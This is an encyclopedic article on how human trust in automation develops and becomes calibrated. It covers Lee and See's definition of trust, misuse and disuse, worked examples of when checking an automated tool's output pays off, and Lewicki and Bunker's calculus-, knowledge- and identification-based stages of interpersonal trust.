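# How user trust in automation develops and becomes calibrated: Lewicki and Bunker's stages, Hoff and Bashir's layers, and trust maturity

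## Trust and reliance on automated systems

Trust in automation is a person's attitude toward a machine that does part of their work, such as an autopilot, an alarm, or a program that recommends a diagnosis. Psychologists and engineers have studied it since the 1970s, mostly within human factors, the discipline concerned with how people and technical systems work together. Trust matters because people tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they don't, and either choice can be a mistake. Trust also changes with experience, and much of the research is about how it changes and whether it ends up matching what the system can do.

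Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act or acting on its output. Trustworthiness is a property of the system in given conditions, and the user's feelings don't change it. For example, a driver has a new car that can hold its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. At first she doubts that the system will cope with a sharp bend, and she has this doubt whether the system is on or off. When she is tired and in slow traffic, she relies on it anyway. Within a few days she thinks rather well of it. Then heavy rain hides the lane markings from the car's cameras. She still trusts the system as much as before and keeps it on, but it is less trustworthy because it now performs worse at what she trusts it to do.

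Sheridan (2019) points out in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* that some papers use "trustworthiness" to mean the user's judgement of the machine rather than a quality of the machine itself. He lists seven attributes of trust. Five belong to the automation: how rarely it makes errors, how useful it is, how well it handles variations of the task, how understandable it is, and whether it signals what it will do next. The other two, familiarity with the automation and dependence on it, belong to the user.

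### The definition of trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the field, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Many later studies use this definition.

Earlier writers had variously defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, and the risky act itself. Lee and See organise these definitions using a model from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a driver who believes that the system missed a lane marking yesterday may feel uneasy about it and plan to leave it off on the ring road, though she may not follow that plan. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, which in this example corresponds to the driver's unease.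 A researcher who instead defines trust as the act of switching the system on will count every reason for doing so, including tiredness, as trust.

The agent in the definition can be any person or machine that acts on someone's behalf. The goals matter because trust is an issue only when a person depends on the agent for something she wants.

Trust matters when users are uncertain about what a system can do. If the driver had a complete list of the bends the system can and cannot take, she could look up the next bend and would not need trust. Real systems are too complicated for such a list, and situations arise that no procedure covers. Users then decide based on trust because they lack full understanding, which is also why trust matters less in stable workplaces that run on fixed procedures.

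A driver in a simulator may still expect the system to take a bend, but she loses nothing if it fails, so her expectation is only a forecast. Lee and See take the idea of vulnerability from a 1995 paper on trust in organisations by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. A later review, *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, also concludes that people need trust only where there is a risk or they perceive one. The review found little research that tests this directly, though in the studies it did find, the presence of risk affected how people behaved toward automation. This is awkward for the field because many of its experiments take place in laboratories, where participants seldom have much to lose.

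Not all researchers use this definition. Sheridan describes trust as a propensity to accept vulnerability and use the automation nevertheless, and he allows actual use as a measure of trust, which recombines attitude and behaviour.

### How the subject began

The concept of trust in automation came from research on trust between people. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 1975, and again with a co-author in 1984, that trust might shape how people deal with automation just as it shapes how they deal with one another. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports that computer-based decision aids attracted wide interest in the early 1980s, and that early studies found users tended to follow the advice even when it was plainly wrong. In the late 1980s, researchers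 also worried about the reliability and safety of nuclear power plants.

Bonnie Muir's 1987 model described how trust between humans and machines changes, with the aim of matching users' trust in decision aids to what the aids could do. Muir argued that trust in a machine develops through stages like those psychologists had described in close relationships, where a person first finds the other predictable, then dependable, and finally has faith in them. This relied on the large assumption that the attitude people form toward partners and colleagues has a counterpart toward a machine such as a pump controller. Roy Lewicki and Barbara Bunker proposed their own stages for relationships between people in the 1990s.

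Many of the experiments that followed used simulated industrial plants, which keep the essentials of a real process but are simple enough for controlled experiments. John Lee's doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), considered operators' trust together with their self-confidence. Lee later wrote the 2004 review with Katrina See.

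### Misuse and disuse

The standard terms for poor reliance on automation come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor automation poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. For example, leaving lane-keeping on in heavy rain is misuse, while switching it off for good after one clumsy correction is disuse.

Lee and See describe cases of both too much and too little reliance on automation. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. By contrast, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

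False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. For example, a collision warning might catch 99 of every 100 real dangers and sound in only 1 of every 100 harmless moments. If one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, a million moments contain 100 dangers, which produce 99 correct warnings, and 999,900 harmless moments, which produce about 10,000 false ones. Only about one warning in a hundred is real, so a driver who learns to ignore them is responding sensibly, but she will also miss the 99 correct ones.

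Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine does not do. Abuse can lead to misuse and disuse by operators.

Researchers use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capability. Trust that exceeds capability can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it can lead to disuse. Both terms describe conduct, which does not always follow trust. A person can misuse a system she does not trust, or leave one she trusts switched off.

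### Why trust and reliance come apart

Early evidence linked trust in automation closely to its use, but reviews of the wider literature have found a weaker relationship. In the plant simulations of Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, operators' trust in the automation correlated highly with their use of it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, collected the published correlations and found that across people they were quite low on average, so those who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more. Some of the confusion between trust and dependence may date back to an early paper in which Sheridan suggested that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, argues that this paper set a precedent for treating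 the two as nearly the same thing.

Trust can influence reliance even when the two are only weakly correlated across people. One driver may rate her trust at 9 out of 10 but seldom use the system because she enjoys driving, while another rates his at 5 and uses it every day on a long commute. If each would use it more after a rise in trust, then trust affects reliance in both drivers, even though comparing them would not reveal the effect.

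Self-confidence is the best-studied influence on reliance other than trust. In experiments published in 1994, Lee and Neville Moray found that operators tended to prefer manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust in the automatic controller was low, and automatic control when their self-confidence was low. On this account, the gap between trust and self-confidence drives the choice. For example, an experienced driver who rates her trust in the system at 7 and her confidence in her own driving at 9 will steer. Her son, who passed his test last month and gives ratings of 5 and 3, will leave the system on, so he relies on it more than she does even though he trusts it less.

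Other studies that Lee and See review are consistent with this. Errors in a navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were sure of themselves, than in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. In one experiment, the automation's performance was modelled on the participants' own behaviour and was exactly as accurate as theirs, but they still had more confidence in themselves.

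Patton tested the account again in three experiments. In a simulated warehouse, people with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. Making the task harder changed neither their use nor their self-confidence, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a task does lower someone's confidence. In the second experiment, people had to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In the third, both perceived workload and changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence influenced use.

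Workload also influenced reliance in a study of 17 active-duty military aviators, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). The aviators performed four simulated cockpit tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. Neither their general propensity to trust automation nor their trust in this system, both measured by questionnaire, predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to follow the system's prompts to switch automation on when their workload was higher, and they handed over tracking and resource management, the tasks that kept changing, more readily than the others. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of trust, but the influence of workload was strong enough to detect.

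People also check automation less when they are busy. Lee and See describe experiments in which people with several other tasks missed failures of a highly reliable automated system, whereas people whose only task was to watch the automation caught almost all of them. Researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiments with experienced pilots and with rarer faults.

A person who has no other way of doing a job in the time available will use the tool whether or not she trusts it. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) observe in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that many software developers adopt AI coding assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. They criticise studies that measure a developer's trust by the share of suggestions she accepts, since time pressure and the kind of task also affect acceptance. Conversely, an operator may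 trust a system and mean to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A driver in her first week with a system may switch it on in an empty car park because she does not yet know whether to trust it.

### Measuring trust once and measuring it repeatedly

Reliance feeds back into trust. A driver who leaves lane-keeping on sees how it handles bends, but if she turns it off, she learns nothing more about it and has little basis for trusting it more. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop in which a small initial difference can widen. Someone slightly more inclined to trust the system uses it, sees it work and trusts it more, while someone else takes manual control and keeps it. This feedback is strongest for automation that acts, because a driver can't observe lane-keeping that is off, whereas she can ignore a speed-limit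 display and still notice whether it is right.

Most research takes a snapshot view of trust, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), measuring it with a questionnaire at the end of a study. This records only one point in trust as it develops. Suppose that two drivers both rate their trust in a car at 60 out of 100 on Friday. One began the week at 90 and lost trust after the car braked hard for a shadow. The other began at 30 and has grown steadily more comfortable. Their Friday ratings match, but they have learned opposite things about the car, so there is no reason to expect their ratings to match a week later.

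In a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after every trial. They could set each of the plant's two pumps and its heater to manual or automatic control. The experimenters made a pump fail on trials 26 and 40. Trust ratings rose gradually while the pump worked and fell sharply when it failed. A single rating after trial 60 would not have shown this pattern.

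Yang and colleagues extended this method with 75 adults, who each completed 40 trials of a task in which they picked which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, participants chose a picture, received a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right, and rated their trust in the aid on a sliding scale. Subtracting each rating from the next gives 39 changes in trust per person, which the researchers can compare with what the aid and the participant had just done. The stakes were low, a bonus of one to five dollars for good performance, so participants experienced little of the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition of trust. Rating their trust after every answer may also have led participants to watch the aid's mistakes more closely than they would at work.

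## What calibrated trust means

Lee and See show calibration on a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and a person's trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, where the two match. Overtrust lies above it, and undertrust, which they call distrust, lies below it. A person's trust can match the system's capability on average and still be wrong for each thing the system does, so Lee and See add two more properties, resolution and specificity.

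Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. Functional specificity is high when a person trusts each function or mode according to how well it works, and low when she has one level of trust for the whole system. Temporal specificity is high when her trust follows capability from moment to moment, including when the situation changes, and low when it follows only long-term changes.

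Any of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose that over a year a car's lane-keeping handles 90% of the situations it meets and its automatic parking handles 50%, and that a driver rates her trust in each from 0 to 100. If her ratings are 100 and 60, only calibration has failed. She sees the full difference between the functions but rates both 10 points too high. If her ratings are 72 and 68, resolution has failed. She knows which function is better, and her average of 70 is right, but her ratings differ by only 4 points when the functions differ by 40.

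Her trust lacks functional specificity if she rates the car as a whole at 70 and never considers the functions separately. She might still rate a better car higher and a worse one lower, each by the right amount. Her trust lacks temporal specificity if she correctly rates the functions at 90 and 50 over the year but still rates lane-keeping at 90 in heavy rain, when it copes with only 40% of situations.

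### Two users with the same average

Suppose an insurer has a tool that assesses claims. Of every 1,000 claims, 800 are routine, and the tool is right on 95% of them. The other 200 are unusual, and it is right on 50% of those. Overall, it gets 760 + 100 = 860 claims right, or 86%. Two assessors, Ines and Omar, use the tool. Working alone, each is right on 80% of both kinds of claim.

Ines trusts the tool 86% on every claim. Since her own accuracy is 80%, she always relies on it and gets 86% right. Omar trusts it 95% on routine claims and 50% on unusual ones. He relies on it for the routine claims, getting 760 right, and does the unusual ones himself, getting another 160 right. His total is 920 out of 1,000, or 92%.

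Both assessors are calibrated on average, because Omar's trust also averages 86% over the 1,000 claims. Given what she knows, Ines's best choice is to rely on the tool for every claim, since that beats working alone. However, she trusts the tool equally on all claims even though its capability ranges from 50% to 95%, and as a result she gets 60 more claims wrong in every 1,000.

Her calibration also depends on the mix of claims. If half of next year's claims are unusual, the tool will be right on only 72.5% of all claims, and her trust level of 86% will be overtrust. If she still relies on it for every claim, she will do worse than she would alone, while Omar will get 87.5% right without changing his views.

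Omar's advantage depends on recognising an unusual claim before he knows the answer. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They imagine a model that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but does much better on some kinds of case than on others. If an explanation reveals where the model does better, the user has grounds to trust it on those cases, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. For example, if a credit-scoring model is right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of an equal number of self-employed ones, a lender who knows this can accept its answers for the salaried applicants, reverse them for the self-employed, and be right 90% of the time.

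An unusual task may also look routine. In an experiment discussed in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants an AI model and a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but the model handled badly. These consultants worked faster than a control group without the model but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model as they would on ordinary work, or they may have checked little because a mistake would have few consequences for them. Lijo points out that the published data fit both explanations.

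### When checking pays

Ines and Omar could only accept the tool's answer or do the claim themselves. Often a user can also check the answer. Whether she should depends on how much time and effort a check takes and how good the tool is.

Suppose that the tool is right with probability *p*, that an uncaught error causes a loss of *L*, and that a check catches every error but takes time and effort equivalent to a loss of *c*. The expected loss from relying on the tool unchecked is (1 − *p*) × *L* per task, so the user should do so only when this is less than *c*. With *L* = 100 and *c* = 3, a tool with *p* = 0.95 has an expected loss of 5 per task, so the user should check. At *p* = 0.98 the expected loss is 2, so the user should rely on the tool unchecked. The break-even point is *p* = 0.97.

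Poor calibration harms the user here only if it puts her estimate on the wrong side of 0.97. If *p* is really 0.95, a user who thinks it is 0.80 is far off but still checks, as she should. A user who thinks it is 0.98 is closer to the truth, but she skips the checks and loses 2 per task on average.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derives the same rule in a model of researchers who decide which papers to verify, with the author's reputation in place of *p*. These researchers can also ignore a paper. They trust authors with high reputations, ignore those with low ones, and check only those in between. As checking takes more effort, the range they check narrows from both ends. A person may therefore stop checking because checks now take longer, even if they trust the source no more than before.

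Real checks miss some errors. A check that catches a share *h* of them saves *h* × (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, and relying on the tool unchecked is better than checking when this is less than *c*. At *p* = 0.95, a check that catches half the errors saves 2.5, which is less than *c* = 3, so checking is no longer worthwhile. The break-even point falls from 0.97 to 0.94. The tool is no safer, though, because relying on it unchecked still leads to an average loss of 5 per task, and the user may do better to do the work herself.

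Whether a user should accept a recommendation depends on effort as well as accuracy. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) models a user who either accepts a recommendation or solves the task herself. In one case, a correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and the effort of solving the task subtracts 0.5. A user who is always right gains 0.5 by solving it. Accepting gains her 2*p* − 1 on average, where *p* is the probability that the recommendation is correct, so even she should accept whenever *p* is above 0.75.

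Checks also vary in depth. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) observes that early checks catch the obvious errors, while deeper ones require more work, such as redoing a calculation or consulting an expert. A quick look can therefore be worthwhile when a full check is not. At *p* = 0.98, the full check above is not worthwhile, but a quick look that costs 0.5 and catches 40% of errors saves 0.8.

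Lijo treats checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to turn up an error. In his example, an existing error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to fix, while an error that escapes adds 600 minutes of work later. Checking saves time overall only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If the true error rate is above about 8.5%, a worker who believes it is ten times lower saves about 12 minutes of working time per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once escaped errors are counted. A worker who believes it is ten times higher loses only about 7 minutes. These amounts depend on the search curve Lijo assumes, but in his model overtrust never makes work slower or better, whatever the curve's shape.

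A user also has to find out what *p* is. Lijo calculates that she would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. With *L* = 100 and *c* = 3, the limit is 3%, and she would need to check about 100 drafts without finding an error.

The simple rule treats each output separately, but an AI agent on a long task can build many later steps on one early mistake, so *L* grows the longer the mistake goes unnoticed. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled when such an agent should pause for confirmation, then had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes. Pausing at the points set by the model cut the time to finish a task by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

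### Whether trust and capability share a scale

This arithmetic assumes that a trust score of 86 and an accuracy of 86% are equal. If trust is an attitude, as Lee and See define it, there is no obvious reason they should be. A driver who rates her trust in lane-keeping as 6 out of 7 on a questionnaire is not necessarily predicting that it will handle six bends in seven.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, ran into this problem with a chatbot that compared its users' trust with its own trustworthiness as they worked, each expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The starting value for trustworthiness, 0.925, was the underlying language model's score on a general benchmark. The starting values for trust came from a questionnaire and ranged from 0.540 to 0.746. All 15 sessions therefore began in a state of undertrust, although the participants had reported a fairly positive intention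 to trust the chatbot, averaging 5.0 out of 7. Ding and colleagues attribute the undertrust to a mismatch between the two measurements. The benchmark was also a poor guide to how well the chatbot would handle the hiring, financial and legal tasks in the study.

Trust and distrust may be two separate dimensions. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the questionnaire that researchers use most often to measure trust in AI, with 1,485 participants who rated both trustworthy and untrustworthy systems. Its designers intended a single scale from distrust to trust, but the answers fit two scales better, so a person could score high on both. Part of this split may come from the wording, because the distrust items are also the negatively worded ones. But if trust and distrust are separate, a single trust score cannot place a user on Lee and See's graph.

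A researcher can compare a user's trust with a system's accuracy in the same unit by asking her how many of the next 100 answers she expects to be right. However, her answer measures a belief, whereas Lee and See define trust as an attitude. Two people who both expect 86 right answers may feel quite differently about the 14 wrong ones.

Ordinal comparisons avoid some of this difficulty because they don't require a common scale. A researcher can check whether a person trusts the better function more, or whether her trust falls when accuracy falls. These comparisons need a separate trust rating for each function or condition, which many studies don't collect. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still measures trust with one global self-report, even though calibration concerns how trust relates to capability in the conditions users encounter.

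Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to applying the idea of calibration to many of the decisions where it is now used. They argue that it presupposes a known right answer, a stable standard for judging the system, and a settled question. In their example, a hiker in fog asks an AI tool which path to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the tool's measurement of distance, but that is little evidence that she decided well, because she might have done better to wait or turn back.

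This objection also limits the rule for checking, which needs values for *p* and *L*. The hiker has neither for the question that matters to her. The objection does not affect the insurance example, where someone can eventually find out whether an assessment was right. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems like this.

### Calibrated, appropriate and warranted trust

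A person's trust can match a system's capability by luck. For example, an assessor might correctly believe that the claims tool is right 86% of the time, but only because its interface looks expensive. Her trust is still calibrated under Lee and See's definition, which requires only that trust match capability.

Boley and Sun (2022), in *Trust Calibration as a Function of the Evolution of Uncertainty*, describe a similar case in software for exploring data. An analyst may be wrong about where the uncertainties in her data lie and still have about the right amount of trust overall. They think this will be temporary, because she will meet errors she did not expect, and the surprise may reduce her trust.

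Jacovi and Miller call trust "warranted" if the system's trustworthiness causes it, which excludes trust that is right by luck. They propose testing this by measuring a person's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring her trust again. If the claims tool's accuracy fell to 60% behind the same interface, the assessor who likes the interface would still trust it at 86%, so her trust was never warranted. They accept that trust in a good system can be unwarranted even if it is never betrayed.

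Writers on the subject use these terms inconsistently. Jacovi and Miller say that warranted trust is sometimes called calibrated trust. According to Baltes and colleagues, philosophers call calibrated trust "well-grounded" and also ask whether it is justified and plausible. Trust that matches a system's trustworthiness by luck might not meet those further conditions. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and found that "calibrated trust" was the most common term and that the same term often had more than one definition. They propose that trust is appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness, however the person formed that belief. They reserve "calibrated" for trust that has reached this point through correction over repeated use.

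The definitions give different verdicts on users of a tool that is right 86% of the time:

| User | Calibrated, for Lee and See | Appropriate, for Mehrotra and colleagues | Calibrated, for Mehrotra and colleagues | Warranted, for Jacovi and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts it at 86% because it looks expensive | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Trusts it at 86% from the first day because of an accurate test report | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
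| Began at 60% and moved to 86% after seeing its results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trusts it at 95%, but would trust it less if it got worse | No | No | No | Yes |

The last user's trust passes Jacovi and Miller's test because it responds to the tool's capability, but it is still too high. "Warranted" is therefore an imperfect replacement for "calibrated". Mehrotra and colleagues expect warranted trust to be appropriate in most cases, but the causal definition does not guarantee it.

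Some studies in their review define appropriate trust by what people do. One measures the share of tasks on which a person either uses a right answer from the model or doesn't use a wrong one. Ines, who accepts everything, scores 86% on this measure. Omar accepts 760 right answers on routine claims and sets aside 100 wrong ones on unusual claims, so he also scores 86%, although he gets 60 more claims right than Ines.

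## Lewicki and Bunker's stages of trust between people

*Developing and Maintaining Trust in Work Relationships* (Lewicki and Bunker, 1996) describes trust between people as developing in three stages. Calculus-based trust rests on what each person would gain or lose by keeping or breaking the relationship. Knowledge-based trust rests on knowing the other person well enough to predict what they will do. Identification-based trust rests on shared aims and values, so one person can act for the other. Trust can deepen from stage to stage or fall back to an earlier one.

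### From laboratory games to business relationships

Roy Lewicki and Barbara Bunker were graduate students together at Columbia University, where Lewicki's advisor was the social psychologist Morton Deutsch. They quote Deutsch's 1958 definition of trust, in which a person trusts when she expects something to happen and acts on that expectation, even though she would lose more if it didn't happen than she would gain if it did.

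Suppose a woman lends a colleague her car in return for help with moving house. If he returns it undamaged, she is better off by 50, and if he wrecks it, she loses 950. She comes out ahead on average only if the chance of getting it back safely is above 95%, so lending it shows a lot of confidence in him. If she stood to gain 950 and lose 50, she would come out ahead on average at any chance above 5%, so lending it would show hardly any confidence.

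Deutsch and others studied trust with games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Researchers counted a cooperative move as a sign of trust. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie point out in their review of this research, *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (2006), that a player may also change moves out of boredom or by mistake. The players generally had no history together, so researchers could learn little from the games about trust between people who have known each other for years.

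In *Trust dynamics and repair*, a 2017 interview with Nicole Gillespie, Lewicki recalls that the topic then largely disappeared from research for almost twenty years. He and Bunker took it up again in the early 1990s for a book honouring Deutsch. They often used marriages, partnerships and long friendships as examples, and came to think that trust in these differed in kind from trust between a buyer and seller who meet once.

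Lewicki was then also working with Blair Sheppard. In *Business on a handshake*, Shapiro, Sheppard and Cheraskin (1992) had just proposed that trust in business has three bases: deterrence, knowledge and identification. Deterrence-based trust exists when a person would lose more than they would gain by cheating, because the other side would end the relationship or retaliate.

For example, a café owner, Marta, buys bread from a baker, Tomas, who makes a profit of 50 a week from her orders. One morning he could save 200 by passing off yesterday's loaves as fresh, but if she noticed, she would stop buying from him. If he expects to supply her for another 30 weeks, he would be risking 1,500 to save 200, so Marta has reason to trust him. If he knows that she will close the café in two weeks, he would be risking only 100, and she has much less reason to trust him.

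Shapiro and colleagues thought three things strengthen deterrence. Repeated dealings make the relationship worth more, and dealings on several matters give the two sides more points of contact. The third is reputation, which the other person can damage. For example, Tomas could lose the orders of other café owners if Marta told them about the stale bread.

On this account, people are wary of each other at first, and Lewicki and colleagues describe this kind of trust as starting "below zero". It rises above zero when the two sides get to know each other, and deterrence makes it safer for them to do so. If Marta tells Tomas which months she is short of cash, he learns when she could least afford to change bakers. He is less likely to take advantage of that if doing so would lose him her business later.

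Lewicki and Bunker largely kept the definitions of knowledge-based and identification-based trust but made two changes. They replaced deterrence-based trust with calculus-based trust, which depends on the benefits of a relationship as well as the penalties for betraying it. Marta's reasons for trusting Tomas now include what he gains from dealing honestly, such as the customers who ask where she gets her bread. Because benefits count too, trust can start at zero or a little above it.

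Lewicki and Bunker also arranged the bases of trust into successive stages, with every professional relationship starting at the first. Shapiro and colleagues had sometimes treated the bases as separate and sometimes as steps in a progression.

### What each stage rests on

At the calculus stage, people deal with each other at arm's length and attend to risk. Marta might count the loaves each morning and keep another baker's phone number. Lewicki and colleagues list three things that strengthen calculus-based trust: repeated interaction, how much the two sides depend on each other, and the threat to reputation. None of these requires Marta to know much about Tomas as a person, so she would have the same reasons to trust any baker with as much to lose.

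Knowledge-based trust comes from knowing a particular person. After a year, Marta knows that Tomas, her baker, is slow in the week after a holiday, calls before six if a delivery will be late, and would rather send too few loaves than bad ones. She no longer works out what he would lose by cheating her. People build this trust through regular communication and a kind of courtship, in which they learn about each other's reliability and integrity and whether they get on.

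People learn about each other by watching how they respond in different circumstances, so variety matters as well as repetition. Marta would learn little from three hundred ordinary deliveries about what Tomas does when his oven breaks down, but she might learn a good deal from one breakdown. People can gain this knowledge slowly and without trying, as when a parent greets a childcare centre attendant each morning and in time learns about her family. They can also gain it within hours, as two people stuck in a lift might.

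At the identification stage, the two people understand and share each other's wants and values, so each can act on the other's behalf. Suppose Marta and Tomas open a second café together. She can send him to negotiate the lease alone because he knows she would pay more to be near the school, and he wants the same thing. Shapiro and colleagues thought that joint products and goals, a common name, working in the same place and shared values help develop this kind of trust.

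Identification requires a person to treat someone else's interests as a reason for their own actions, as Tomas does with Marta's. A rival baker might understand her preferences as well as Tomas does, and both men could predict what she would do, but the rival might use that knowledge to outbid her for the lease.

### Moving between the stages

Lewicki and Bunker call each transition a "frame change", a basic shift in how one person perceives the other. Lewicki and colleagues describe the move from calculus-based to knowledge-based trust as a shift in focus from differences to common ground. Marta at first watches for signs that Tomas's interests diverge from hers, and later she notices mostly what they agree on. In the move from knowledge-based to identification-based trust, the two people go beyond learning about each other and strengthen what they have in common, while each tries to keep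 a separate identity.

The second transition is the more pronounced, and it also requires strong feeling between the two people. Lewicki and colleagues explain it with research on close relationships by Rusbult and co-workers, who use the same sequence of predictability, dependability and faith that Muir applied to machines. Over time, partners stop seeking the most for themselves and seek the most for the two of them together. Suppose one way of running the new café would bring Tomas 60 and Marta 20, while another would bring them 50 each. Tomas would prefer the first if he considered only his own share, but he prefers the second once he considers their total, which is 100 instead of 80.

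This research also suggests how such trust sustains itself. A person who depends on a partner becomes more committed and makes sacrifices. The partner notices the sacrifices, trusts the person more, and in turn becomes more willing to depend on the relationship.

Most relationships don't get that far. Many settle at knowledge-based trust, and some never leave the calculus stage. Lewicki and Bunker give four reasons for stopping there:

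- The two people need nothing more. A customer of the local dry cleaner wants good cleaning at a fair price, and so long as she gets it neither side expects anything else.
- Rules already govern the dealings. A client trusts her stockbroker partly because securities law restricts what the broker can do.
- The two already know enough about each other to see that the relationship won't develop.
- One of them has broken the other's trust, perhaps more than once.

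None of these is necessarily a failure of the relationship. A customer who tried to get to know her dry cleaner would be putting effort into building trust she doesn't need.

Deterrence and knowledge do not always support each other. The safeguards that let two strangers deal with each other can also keep them from finding out whether they need those safeguards. *Promises and Lies*, an article on how trust develops and recovers, cites a 2002 study by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan in which binding contracts harmed the development of trust. When the other side behaved well under a contract, participants attributed it to the situation and gave the person little credit. Likewise, a stockbroker's client who has never been cheated may have learned that the securities laws work but little about whether the broker is honest.

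### The friend who is always late

Knowledge-based trust depends on being able to predict another person's behavior, so it includes some odd cases. Lewicki and colleagues mention a person who agrees to meet at 7:00 and reliably turns up at 7:30. In Lewicki and Bunker's model, this predictability enhances trust even though the person is "predictably untrustworthy".

The claim has some merit. A friend who is always half an hour late is easier to make plans with than one who is on time on average but may come half an hour early or half an hour late. For a 7:00 dinner, one can book the table for 7:30, or tell him 6:30 and expect him at 7:00. Someone who knows his habits will also take his lateness less personally than a stranger would.

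However, suppose the person meeting him needs someone to be outside her child's school at 3:00, because the child must not wait there alone. She knows her friend well enough to predict confidently that he would arrive at 3:30, so she asks someone else. Automation researchers would describe her trust in his punctuality as very low and well calibrated.

Lewicki and Bunker's own definition of trust makes it hard to count this as trust. They adopt Susan Boon and John Holmes's definition, in which trust is a state of confident positive expectations about another's motives in situations that involve risk. The friend's habit supports a confident expectation, but hardly a positive one. Lewicki and Bunker also cite David Lewis and Andrew Weigert's argument that trust is confidence in the face of risk and more than predictability.

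As a defender of the model might point out, the woman does seem to trust her friend to come by 7:30, and she could not have done so before she knew him. But her knowledge then has a different role in the model, as the reason she expects him to keep a more modest promise. If she knew him equally well but he cancelled half the time, her knowledge would support no such expectation. If knowledge can either raise or lower trust, it is odd to treat it as a higher stage of trust.

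### When someone breaks trust

While working on the 1996 chapter, Lewicki and Bunker compared trust to the children's game Chutes and Ladders. A person climbs a ladder by keeping her word and slides back down a chute by breaking it. In their stage model, what the injured person loses depends on the stage the relationship had reached.

If Tomas delivers stale bread in his first month, Marta has to recalculate whether he is worth buying from. She can ask for a discount, check more carefully or go to another baker, and she loses little more than the bread. If he fails to deliver in the second year and doesn't telephone, he has contradicted what she thought she knew about him, and the damage depends on the reason. She can keep her opinion of him if he was in hospital, but if he sold her loaves to someone who paid more, she was wrong about him and may wonder what else she has misjudged. If she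 finds, once they are partners, that he has negotiated a lease that favours his half of the business, she has reason to doubt that they want the same things, which was why she let him act for her at all.

In *Trust dynamics and repair*, Lewicki says that betrayal is so traumatic where trust is high and distrust low because the injured person didn't expect it. They also lose face when they realise how naive they have been. He thinks even the healthiest relationship should keep some suspicion and caution, meaning that people should keep revising their judgement of each other as things change. Gillespie mentions a study by Stevens and colleagues (2015) that followed pairs over time, in which dealing with small deviations before they did damage effectively maintained a good level of trust.

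In the 1996 chapter, repairing trust takes work from both the person who broke it and the person who was harmed. The consultancy NOBL Academy, in advice for colleagues adapted from Lewicki and Bunker, recommends that the person at fault begin by acknowledging the violation rather than hoping it will go unnoticed.

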